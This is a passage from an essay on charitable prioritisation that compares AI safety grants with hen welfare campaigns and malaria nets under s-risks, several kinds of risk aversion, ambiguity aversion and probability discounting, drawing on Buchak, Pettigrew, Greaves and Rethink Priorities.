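The greater problem, as with other attempts to shape the long-run future, is that the AI research might raise the s-risk instead of reducing it. If it has a 55% chance of cutting the s-risk by 1 in 10 million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the suffering at stake must be 100 quadrillion hen-years for the research to match the hen grant. If the chances are 50.5% and 49.5%, it must be a quintillion. A future spread across many stars could still contain that much suffering, but the case for the research would then rest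 entirely on a guess that it is slightly more likely to help than to harm. As Ajantaival notes, if reducing s-risks could be the best thing anyone does, increasing them could be the worst, so acting too early is also a danger.

Ajantaival also cites a reply by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, who draws a comparison with chess. Players can't foresee how a game will end, but they know that protecting the king usually helps. Similarly, we might not know which s-risk is most likely but still know that sadistic leaders and bitter conflicts are dangerous. However, chess players learned this from many finished games, and nobody has seen how even one long-run future turned out, which weakens the comparison.

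Medicine may offer a better comparison, which Ajantaival also uses. Doctors can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get, because it lowers the risk of many. Indifference to animals, hatred between groups and cruelty among the powerful may be risk factors of the same sort, and they also cause suffering now. If the hen campaigns make people more willing to protect unfamiliar kinds of minds, the hen grant also reduces s-risks. The two causes would then overlap more, though DiGiovanni warns that widening people's moral concern could also have bad effects.

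### What the two main organisations do now

The two organisations most closely associated with s-risks divide their attention differently between present and future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on advanced AI. According to its *About us* page, its primary ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering in people, animals and possibly artificial minds. It currently works on harmful tendencies in AI systems and on failures of cooperation between them. One of its research agendas covers the personas that AI models take on, and another covers safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining goes.

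In its *2025 Plans*, it said that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. It also started to study when a measure reliably reduces s-risks rather than increasing them.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Ajantaival's essay, committed itself in a 2025 post to the broader aim of preventing the worst suffering of all sentient beings, now and in the long-term future. It works mostly through research and outreach, including books and essays on ethics, and runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks. Ajantaival's suggestions fit this approach because they include better safeguards against malevolent leaders and more concern for suffering in general, as well as safer AI.

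Both organisations are too small to absorb a $100 million grant easily, so a large donor would have to pay for new groups and wait for them to grow. The Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, 2025), and the Center for Reducing Suffering sought $200,000 (*CRS Fundraiser 2025*, 2025).

A small donor might choose between sparing hens from cages and funding the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks. At the hen grant's rate, $400,000 would spare hens 4 million years in cages. If an s-risk would cause suffering equal to 10 quadrillion such years, the same money would do as much good at the Center by lowering the probability of that suffering by 1 in 2.5 billion.

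## Wanting to be sure of making a difference

A gift of $400,000 that lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 2.5 billion will almost certainly change nothing. The AI grant is a much better bet, but it still has a 99.999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Expected value includes no extra penalty for a low chance of success, but many donors want to be fairly sure that their money will help somebody. Some of them therefore give to malaria nets, even though they accept that AI safety has the higher expected value.

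People with difference-making risk aversion look at how much their own act changes, compared with doing nothing, and will give up some expected benefit for a better chance of achieving anything at all. This differs from fear of terrible outcomes for the world as a whole, which usually supports spending against extinction. It also differs from ordinary caution with money, which makes sense because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Altruistic spending loses its value much more slowly, according to *Risk aversion*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The last child saved from malaria matters as much as the first, so a donor who prefers saving ten people for certain to a 2% chance of saving 1,000 must object to the risk itself.

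### The risk-weighted formula

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy, uses a formula that she and her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck adapted from the philosopher Lara Buchak. List the possible results of an act from worst to best, and measure each by the difference the act makes. The act is then worth

x₁ + r(p₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

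where x₁ is the worst result, x₂ is the next worst, and each p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r turns probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a chance of one half counts as a quarter, and a chance of 1 in 100 counts as 1 in 10,000. Squaring has a simple meaning: it values a gamble at what one would expect from the worse of two independent tries.

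An act that either saves a given number of lives or does nothing has a value of p² times that number, where p is its chance of success. The AI grant's 1-in-100,000 chance counts as 1 in 10 billion, so saving the 8.2 billion people alive today counts for 0.82 of a life. The nets protect so many children that the number of lives they save is nearly certain, so they still count for about 20,000. With 100 trillion future people, the AI grant counts for 10,000 lives, half as many as the nets. Its value exceeds that of the nets only if the future holds more than 200 trillion people.

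Squaring p is a strong form of risk aversion. If a donor can either save ten people for certain or gamble on saving 1,000, a donor who maximises expected value prefers the gamble when its chance of success is above 1%, while one who squares p requires a chance above 10%. The middle rows of the table raise p to a power between 1 and 2. The nets count for about 20,000 lives in every row.

| Chance the donor needs | AI grant, present lives only | AI grant, with 100 trillion future people | Pessimistic AI grant, with 100 trillion future people |
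|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (expected value) | 82,000 | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 3% | 2,200 | 27 million | 1.3 million |
| 5% | 170 | 2.1 million | 60,000 |
| 10% (squared) | 0.82 | 10,000 | 100 |

If only present lives count, a donor who needs more than about a 1.7% chance of making a difference prefers the nets to the main AI grant. If future people count too, the threshold is about 9%. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, AI leads by 50 to 1 even with squared weights, so a large enough future can outweigh this kind of risk aversion.

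Squaring the probabilities lowers the value of the hen grant only slightly. If there is a 90% chance that hens are sentient, the grant's 1 billion hen-years count as 900 million in expectation and 810 million when that probability is squared.

### The chance of doing harm

In these sums the worst the AI grant can do is nothing. But safety work could backfire, as a pause in AI development might.

Suppose the grant has a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 0.1-in-100,000 chance of causing it. The net cut in risk is still 1 in 100,000, so the expected value stays the same. But with squared weights, the one-in-a-million chance of harm counts as two in a million, while the chance of success counts as about 1 in 8 billion. The grant then has a value of minus 16,400 present lives, or minus 200 million lives if 100 trillion future people count. The formula therefore ranks the grant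 below doing nothing, even though it is eleven times more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

The grant also scores below zero for the less risk-averse donor in the 3% row. With squared weights and the original 1-in-100,000 chance of success, it breaks even only if the chance of harm is 200,000 times smaller than the chance of success, and nobody can claim that much confidence about AI policy.

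Bed nets pose a similar problem for anyone who cares about animals. A reader of Clatterbuck's 2024 essay on the subject pointed out that saving people could harm animals, since people eat meat and change wild habitats. A donor who is very averse to doing harm might then avoid saving lives, or do nothing at all. The reader suggested giving less weight to both large harms and large benefits, which would reduce the paralysis but also make the donor less careful about disasters.

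### Nine projects under different attitudes to risk

Rethink Priorities compared nine projects. Two were in global health: malaria nets, and a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success. Three were for animals: cage-free campaigns for hens, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical programme to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds. The other four aimed to reduce existential and other catastrophic risks. The two "risky" ones were less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire than the two "conservative" ones, but had larger expected effects. One project of each kind had effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years, and the other had effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

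Duffy then applied several attitudes to risk. Two of her models count only catastrophes that the money prevents. The first uses the formula above, for a donor at the 5% level. The second gives a bad result more weight the larger the harm. A third counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened, and the donor worries only about the size of that reduction. Another puts extra weight on the worst states of the world as a whole, such as one in which hens suffer immensely and humanity loses its future.

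The scores below come from the version that Rethink Priorities corrected in November 2023. Each score is an exponent of ten, so 3 means a benefit of about 1,000 units per $1,000, and −3 means a loss of about 1,000 units. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Disasters prevented, weighted by probability | Disasters prevented, weighted by size of harm | Lower risk, mild caution | Lower risk, strong caution | Worst states of the world |
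|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, risky, long effects | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 | 3.7 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe, conservative, long effects | 4.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Catastrophe, risky, shorter effects | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 2.3 |
| Catastrophe, conservative, shorter effects | 2.8 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
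| Hens, cage-free | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

All four catastrophe projects do worse than nothing if a donor wants credit only for disasters prevented. Duffy found that even a donor who needs only a 3% chance in the test above would not fund any of them. This is because a small chance of making things worse keeps its full weight or more, while the chance of success counts for less.

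A donor who cares about lowering the risk reaches a very different ranking. The conservative project with long effects comes first in both of those columns, far ahead of the work on hens, and only the risky projects fall sharply when the donor is very cautious. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether making a difference means having reduced the danger, which careful AI safety work can provide with fair confidence, or having saved the world, which almost no donor will do.

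The hen campaigns do well throughout, falling below zero only at the strictest setting of the model that weights harm by its size, because of a small chance that they do serious harm. Shrimp do less well under risk aversion because Duffy gives them only about a 40% chance of being sentient. The road safety campaign has roughly the same expected value as nets, but low to moderate aversion to the risk of achieving nothing cuts its relative value by at least half, so this aversion also changes rankings within a cause.

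Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses, and she left out side effects and diminishing returns. One reader asked how cage-free farming affects ants and termites, whose welfare it might raise or lower. This kind of uncertainty matters far more to a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference than to one who cares only about the average outcome, because it adds another way the donation could do harm.

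### Why the attitude can make the world worse

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that these preferences cannot come from pure benevolence. A benevolent person wants the world to be better, while someone who wants to make a difference cares about their own effect on it, and these aims can favor different outcomes. In one example, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before a man who is better placed to do it can react, because she wants to be the rescuer. In another, Jon is about to help after a landslide and hopes it was severe, because he would then save six people rather than two, even though 14 would die rather than one. Similarly, nobody would hope for a severe illness because treatment would save more years of life.

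Jon's wish does no harm because he can't choose the landslide, but risk aversion can affect what people do. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails if a donor does nothing. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who squares probabilities picks A, because a half chance of adding 21 then counts as a quarter chance, worth only 5.25. But A leaves the world at 20 or 10 with equal chances, and B leaves it at 10 or 21. B stochastically dominates A and is better for the world on any sensible view, because it offers the same chance of 10 and replaces the chance of 20 with an equal chance of 21.

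The problem comes from comparing results toss by toss. In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) considers sorting the possible worlds under each option from worst to best, then comparing the worst with the worst under inaction and the best with the best. A then adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 11, so the donor picks B. Sorting would also remove the penalty for harm in the AI example, because the only difference left is a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of extinction. But most of the fixes St Jules discusses allow a third option to change how the first two compare, and they could favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does.

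The second argument in Greaves and colleagues involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds if both people choose them. Each person considers only their own project, dislikes the even chance of saving no one, and chooses the safe one. Together they save four lives and do some harm, but the two risky projects would have saved four lives without any harm. With squared weights, each person values the risky project the same as saving one life for certain, so each would accept doing harm almost as bad as one death to avoid it.

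Purely benevolent people can also end up with a bad result, for instance if two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants, but they would do better if they knew each other's plans. Rio and Renzo could know everything about each other's choices and still choose badly, because each would rather be sure of having saved someone. Greaves and colleagues show that people who share the same beliefs and maximise the same expected value always have a way to avoid this outcome. The paper also finds that Rio and Renzo's problem arises when donors dislike not knowing the odds of their own impact.

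These examples don't show that a donor who picks nets over AI safety is making the same mistake. Clatterbuck thinks that choice is probably not stochastically dominated. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that it often would be if we are uncertain enough about how good or bad the rest of the world is. The option with the higher expected value would then nearly always give better odds of reaching any given level of total value, unless its chance of success is extremely small. One reader of Duffy's report doubted that this works in practice, because Tarsney's argument needs our uncertainty about the rest of the world to be independent of the value of our own projects. The reader argued that this uncertainty is largely about questions such as how much brain size matters, and the answers would change the value of our projects too.

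### What can be said in its favour

People may want to be sure of making a difference because they want their lives to mean something. A donor who gives up comforts for decades to fund AI safety may feel the sacrifice was for nothing if the money changes nothing, while a donor who funds bed nets can be confident that children are alive because of the donation. Greaves and colleagues accept that the desire for meaning explains this preference but doubt that it justifies it. Most of these donors hope to find meaning by being benevolent, so it is odd for them to find more meaning in a policy that departs from benevolence.

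Clatterbuck offers better defences. Donors know far more about the effects of their own gifts than about the total value of the world, so considering only their own effects might be a sensible rule of thumb, much as looking after one's own family can be. She admits that the rule ignores information. A person with $100 who needs $1,000 by tomorrow to escape a violent bookmaker should take a long shot, but can see this only by considering their whole situation.

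Making a difference might also matter in itself. We blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely by luck, which suggests we care about what people cause as well as the risks they take. If so, actually saving someone may be better than having had a small chance of saving many. One reader asked whether this view would justify pushing a paramedic aside to perform the rescue badly. Clatterbuck conceded the objection is difficult and suggested that what matters may be that somebody makes a difference, whoever it is.

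In her strongest example, a major philanthropist named Jane moves millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects, which Jane thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. Many of us would object that she is almost certainly wasting the money, and our reason would not be that we want Jane's life to be meaningful. This answers the charge of vanity. It doesn't settle whether the same objection applies to AI safety, because an unsuccessful AI safety grant may still have reduced a real danger, whereas if insects feel nothing, Jane's gift never had any chance of helping them.

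### Whose difference counts

The formula's answer depends on how much of the world's giving one looks at. A person who gives $1,000 to AI safety at the AI grant's rate has a 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction. With squared weights and 100 trillion future people, that counts for a millionth of a life. The same $1,000 spent on nets has roughly a one-in-five chance of saving a child, which counts for 0.04 of a life, so nets score 40,000 times higher. For a $100 million grant, nets score only twice as high, though neither charity's effectiveness per dollar has changed.

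Now suppose that several donors make identical grants, and each cuts the risk by a further 1 in 100,000.

| Number of $100 million grants | AI safety, squared weights, 100 trillion future people | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 100 million | 2 million |

A hundred donors who each judge their own grant will all choose nets, but if they judged their grants together they would prefer AI safety by 50 to 1. Rio and Renzo make a similar mistake, although here the group would also have to accept a gamble. A hundred unrelated projects with even odds would almost certainly include some successes, but a hundred AI safety grants all bear on the same event and together have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing it.

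Pooling doesn't reverse the ranking if only present lives count. Even if 10,000 grants removed a 10% risk, they would save 82 million lives in expectation, while nets at the same rate would save 200 million. But fewer than 200 million people will die of malaria this century, so a society that had already paid for all the nets it needed would still have a reason to turn to AI.

It is hard to say who belongs in the group. Greaves and colleagues note that people who are averse to risk in what they achieve together avoid the trap within their group, but question why the group should include only Rio and Renzo rather than everyone. They suspect that widening the group leads back to ordinary benevolence. Clatterbuck leaves open both this question and whether donors should judge each gift separately or their lifetime giving as a whole.

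Widening the group also doesn't solve the problem that a programme might cause harm. Suppose all of humanity considered a safety programme with an 11% chance of preventing extinction and a 1% chance of causing it. With squared weights, the chance of success counts as 1.2% and the chance of harm as 2%, so humanity would turn the programme down.

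## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Humanity turned that programme down because the formula scored it by the difference it would make, so the 1% chance of causing extinction counted as a separate loss. A person with outcome risk aversion instead ranks the ways the whole world could turn out, whoever causes them, and gives the worst ones more weight than their probability alone would. That person would combine the 11% chance of preventing extinction with the 1% chance of causing it, and strongly welcome the resulting 10-percentage-point cut in the risk.

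The risk-weighted formula stays the same, except that each x is now the value of the whole world. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 10%, extinction is worth nothing, and survival is worth V. With squared weights, the world is worth 0.9² × V, or 0.81V. The AI grant cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, which raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.90001. This adds 0.000018V, 1.8 times the 0.00001V it adds under expected value.

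| Grant ($100 million each), present lives only | Expected value | Own difference, squared weights | Whole world, squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 82,000 | 0.82 | 148,000 |
| AI safety, pessimistic | 8,200 | 0.008 | 15,000 |
| Malaria nets | 20,000 | 20,000 | At most 20,000 |

The multiplier is 2 × (1 − background risk), so it falls as the risk rises. At a 50% risk the grant counts the same as under expected value. At 70% it counts 0.6 times as much, because survival is then an unlikely good outcome, and this formula gives such outcomes less weight.

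### A future worse than extinction

A long and miserable future (an s-risk) could be far worse than an empty one. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance, a wonderful long future 1%, and an equally terrible one 0.1%, while all other futures are worth close to nothing. Preventing extinction makes each of the other futures more likely in proportion to its current probability. The AI grant therefore adds ten times as much probability to the wonderful future as to the terrible one, so expected value favours the grant.

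With squared weights, a small increase in a 1% chance of the best outcome counts for a fiftieth of its size, while an increase in the chance of the worst outcome counts double, so the harm becomes ten times the benefit.

This reversal depends on wonderful futures being rare. If extinction has a 10% chance and every other future is either wonderful or as bad as the wonderful one is good, preventing extinction does harm only if the probability of the terrible future is above about 41%.

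### Pettigrew's argument for earlier extinction

Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000, as the AI grant does. The Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy human life and raises probabilities to the power 1.5, a milder adjustment than squaring. Someone that cautious would rather save 36 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 100.

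| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people, very happy for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10 billion people, miserable for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Under expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years. But with these weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, even though the miserable one is a hundred times less likely. The fund therefore makes the world worse by about 9 million happy years, and the Quiet End Foundation makes it better by about the same amount. The ranking flips when the power used to set the weights is about 1.4.

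Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any starting probability of extinction and for effects between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. The Happy Future Fund then wins if they multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5 at the power 1.5, or about 8 at the power 1.6. Pettigrew also lets both charities spend some of their money on making good futures more likely relative to miserable ones. As the odds of the best future against the worst improve, the fund soon wins at the power 1.5, but at the power 2 it still loses when those odds improve 18-fold.

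The result depends on the value of the mediocre future, which none of his plots varies. If that future lasts a billion years with 10 billion people, the average year of life in it is worth a hundred-millionth of a very happy year. Almost all the probability that the fund takes from extinction goes to this future. If it were worth about seven times as much, the fund would win at the power 1.5, and with squared weights it would win at about ten times. Ten times as much would equal a century of very happy life for 10 billion people, which seems a modest estimate for a billion years. The 100 trillion good lives in the example grants are worth thousands of times more than that.

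Pettigrew doesn't ask anyone to fund extinction. On his overall conclusion, he writes, "I confess, I don't know." In the version he published in 2024, he thinks the conclusions must be wrong but can't find the step that fails. He hopes readers will think harder about how attitudes to risk should enter moral decisions, rather than redirect their giving or abandon longtermism.

### Preventing the miserable future directly

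Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a donor who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, moving probability from misery to a decent future is better than moving the same amount from misery to extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of the miserable future by only 1 in a trillion. A charity that lowered it by the same amount without ending humanity would do more good.

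They also doubt that anyone could end humanity quietly. Voluntary childlessness would work only if everyone complied, so the realistic methods include war and rushing to build dangerous AI. But advanced AI might leave people alive and powerless, which could make the miserable future more likely.

Safety work funded by the AI grant may affect more than the risk of extinction. If it also lowered the chance of the miserable future by 1 in a trillion, it would again be a gain on Pettigrew's numbers. If it raised that chance, perhaps by leading to an AI with almost the right goals, the loss would grow. An outcome-risk-averse donor should therefore care at least as much about how a project affects the worst futures in which humanity survives as about how many people it saves.

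### Whose attitude to risk counts

Pettigrew also argues that donors who are neutral about risk themselves should choose cautiously on behalf of others. His example is a climber leading a roped group of eight. She must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch and can't consult the others. They all agree on the odds and on how bad a fall would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm others, the preferences of the cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are cautious about risk, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor may end up favouring the Quiet End Foundation.

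The argument adapts Buchak's principle that, when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) recounts Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would be tolerable either way, so we should offer ice. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Squaring probabilities gives a ratio of three. She concludes that climate policy should guard especially against the worst cases.

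Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes can't support Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both square the probability of the better outcome, so each values the flip at 2.75 and would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes therefore means not flipping the coin. But Pettigrew's method favours the flip, because it adds up everyone's welfare before applying a shared attitude to the total, and the flip raises the total from 10 to 11 however the coin lands.

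Pettigrew anticipates this kind of case and answers that any plausible rule for maximising total welfare would override both people. Mogensen agrees, but points out that a rule that overrides both people can't be based on respect for their attitudes, which doesn't matter to someone who cares only about total welfare.

Judging a gamble by each person's own prospects creates a different problem when the choice affects who exists. Mogensen thinks people have no level of welfare in worlds where they never exist, so we can't calculate what a gamble is worth to someone who might not exist. He tests a fix that assesses each possible population separately and then weighs the results. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living to one possible outcome lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.55. He knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable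 answers when it isn't.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can change people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a child born now would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, while a child born in ten years would grow up bold and certainly have a satisfactory one. The parents should have waited if we judge by the cautious child's attitude, but shouldn't have if we judge by the bold child's. They also think a duty not to impose serious risks on others without consent would explain most people's intuition about the climbers more naturally than giving extra weight to the cautious does, but they don't claim that such a duty exists.

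Mogensen's reply doesn't apply to donors who are themselves cautious. For them, Pettigrew's argument still depends on his numbers and on whether there are better ways to prevent the miserable future.

### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is the dislike of unknown probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. One way to model this is to calculate the expected value at each plausible probability, then average the lowest and highest results, with more weight on the lowest.

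Buchak applies outcome risk aversion and ambiguity aversion to charitable giving by comparing three programmes with the same expected value. One is almost certain to do a small amount of good, as bed nets do. Another works like insurance, making a catastrophe slightly less likely. The third works like a lottery ticket, making something wonderful slightly more likely. Outcome risk aversion favours the insurance most and the lottery ticket least. Neither this aversion nor a liking for risk ever ranks the near-certain programme first, but ambiguity aversion can.

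Suppose the AI grant might cut the risk of extinction by anything from nothing to 2 in 100,000, and an ambiguity-averse donor puts three-quarters of the weight on the lowest figure and the rest on the highest. The grant then counts as a cut of 0.5 in 100,000, which saves 41,000 people alive today, about twice as many as the nets save. If the range instead runs from a rise of 1 in 100,000 to a cut of 3 in 100,000, the same weights give the grant a value of zero.

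These calculations treat only the effect of the money as uncertain, but the background risk is ambiguous too. Suppose that risk lies between 1% and 19%, and the grant removes one ten-thousandth of it, whatever its level. The same donor puts three-quarters of the weight on 19% and the rest on 1%, which gives an average of 14.5%. The grant then counts as a cut of 1.45 in 100,000, which is 45% larger than at the midpoint of 10%.

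An ambiguity-averse donor gives the most weight to the worst case, so the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on whether safety work does the most good when the danger is greatest. Money for precautions may do a lot in the worst case if the risk is high because companies are careless, but it may do the least good there if the risk is high because nobody can control the AI systems.

Buchak's work also helps explain why people split their donations. Suppose two charities each have an independent, even chance of doing one or two units of good per $100. With squared weights, $200 counts for 2.5 units if it all goes to one charity but about 2.6 if divided equally. However, a cautious donor may prefer to give everything to a charity that insures against a danger already present in the world, so this reason for splitting doesn't by itself favour dividing money between AI safety and nets.

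### Objections from sure losses and sequences of choices

Snowden argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) that people may be risk-averse about their own lives but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. Pettigrew answers that a moral theory of this kind settles which outcomes are best, but not how to choose when we don't know which one will occur.

A more technical objection is that risk-weighted choices can produce a sure loss over time. Suppose programme A depends on a numbered ticket. It saves 1,000 people if the number is between 1 and 89, 2,000 if it is between 90 and 99, and nobody if it is 100. Programme B always saves 1,000. With squared weights, A counts for about 990, so a donor would pay the cost of saving five lives to swap A for B. An official then announces whether the number is above 89. If it is, A has a ten in eleven chance of saving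 2,000 people, which counts for about 1,650, and the donor pays the same amount again to swap back. Whatever the number, the donor saves fewer people than if they had kept A.

A donor who foresees the second swap can avoid this loss by keeping A, even though they prefer B at the start. They could also choose B and stick to it after the announcement, when they would prefer A. A donor who maximises expected value prefers A at both points, so they never face the problem.

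The donor who can't commit would do better if nobody made the announcement, which is odd because the announcement is free and true. Buchak defends refusing free information in some cases because it might be misleading.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case that this defence doesn't cover. There is a 70% chance that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias. Someone who squares probabilities thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of preventing civilisation on the other planet too, and end only itself if the technology fails. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0, ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5.

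Waiting scores worse because it adds a middle outcome in which both planets are empty. The weight on the best outcome falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight on the worst falls only from 0.51 to 0.28. Someone who thinks the gamble is too dangerous for any planet would therefore give up the chance to stop it on the other planet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether that is reason enough to abandon Buchak's theory.

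## Setting aside very small probabilities

Squaring a small probability shrinks it but never removes it, so a large enough future can still outweigh everything else. Some philosophers prefer a stricter rule called probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. At the AI grant's rate, a $5,000 donation has a 1-in-2-billion chance of preventing extinction. Under almost any proposed threshold, that chance counts as zero, however many people might live later.

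### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The usual reason for such a rule is a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) takes the puzzle from Nick Bostrom. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension if you hand over a little money. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him is worth a million happy days in expectation. If you are more doubtful than that, he can promise more.

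Saying that the chance is exactly zero doesn't help, because under the standard rule for updating beliefs, a person who starts at zero can never change their mind, even if the stranger shows them the other dimension.

Critics call the underlying problem fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it implies that any guaranteed benefit is worth giving up for any chance, however small, of a large enough benefit. Expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. A common defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles, but Kosonen describes a case where they don't. Every 50 years, Satan offers humanity a coin toss. Tails means 50 years of agony for everyone, and heads means bliss on an unimaginable number of planets. The coin is so biased that heads almost certainly won't come up in a billion years. If the prize is large enough, maximising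 expected value means accepting every time, and humanity will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

The charge of fanaticism matters for AI because *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) found that, under some plausible assumptions, the utilitarian case for longtermism depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. But a consistent fanatic might not choose AI safety at all. In *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Davis and Wildeford (2023) worry that pure expected value would direct all our money to trying to influence the multiverse or improve the welfare of protons. They think most people who compare causes rule out such schemes in advance, and so already round small probabilities down. A donor who puts AI safety first on expected value may therefore be ignoring probabilities below a threshold they haven't stated.

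### Ignoring outcomes, states or tails

The simplest rule is to drop unlikely outcomes and rescale the other probabilities so that they sum to one. The result then depends on how finely a person divides the outcomes. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century, spread evenly, the chance that it happens in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million. Someone who treated extinction in each hour as a separate outcome could drop all of them and so ignore the entire 10% risk.

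People who follow this rule are also indifferent between getting nothing and getting a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars. A natural fix is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that someone who does this can still prefer an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse.

Another rule is to ignore unlikely states of the world. For the AI grant, the possible states are that AI kills everyone whatever the donor does, that AI kills everyone unless the donor gives, and that everyone survives regardless. The grant matters only in the second state, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a donor whose threshold for ignoring states is higher than that treats the grant as useless. This fits the common intuition that a single gift won't change anything, but the rule can produce circular preferences.

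- Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and nothing otherwise.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on a 1, and $1 otherwise.

A beats B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $20. B beats C, because the 1% chance that C pays $1,000 is too small to count. But C beats A. They pay the same on a 1, and the 1% chance of a 2 is too small to count. On every other number, C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

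Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a better version, tail discounting, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, though they don't endorse it. Tail discounting ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't affect the result, because it doesn't change their order.

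Tail discounting is also much more favorable to AI safety. Kosonen points out that near-term extinction probably lies in the middle of the line from worst to best outcomes, because there is a reasonable chance of a better future and of a worse one. Moving even a minute probability from extinction to survival therefore counts. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a safe future with 100 trillion people. If tail discounting ignores the 1 in 10,000 at each end, it removes only a hundredth of that 1%. The AI grant keeps its full value of 10 million expected lives, and a $5,000 donation is still worth 500 expected lives.

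This result depends on ranking outcomes for the world as a whole. A donor with difference-making risk aversion might instead rank the possible effects of their own gift. Preventing extinction would then be the extreme good outcome, and the donor would leave it out of the calculation.

### Where the threshold goes

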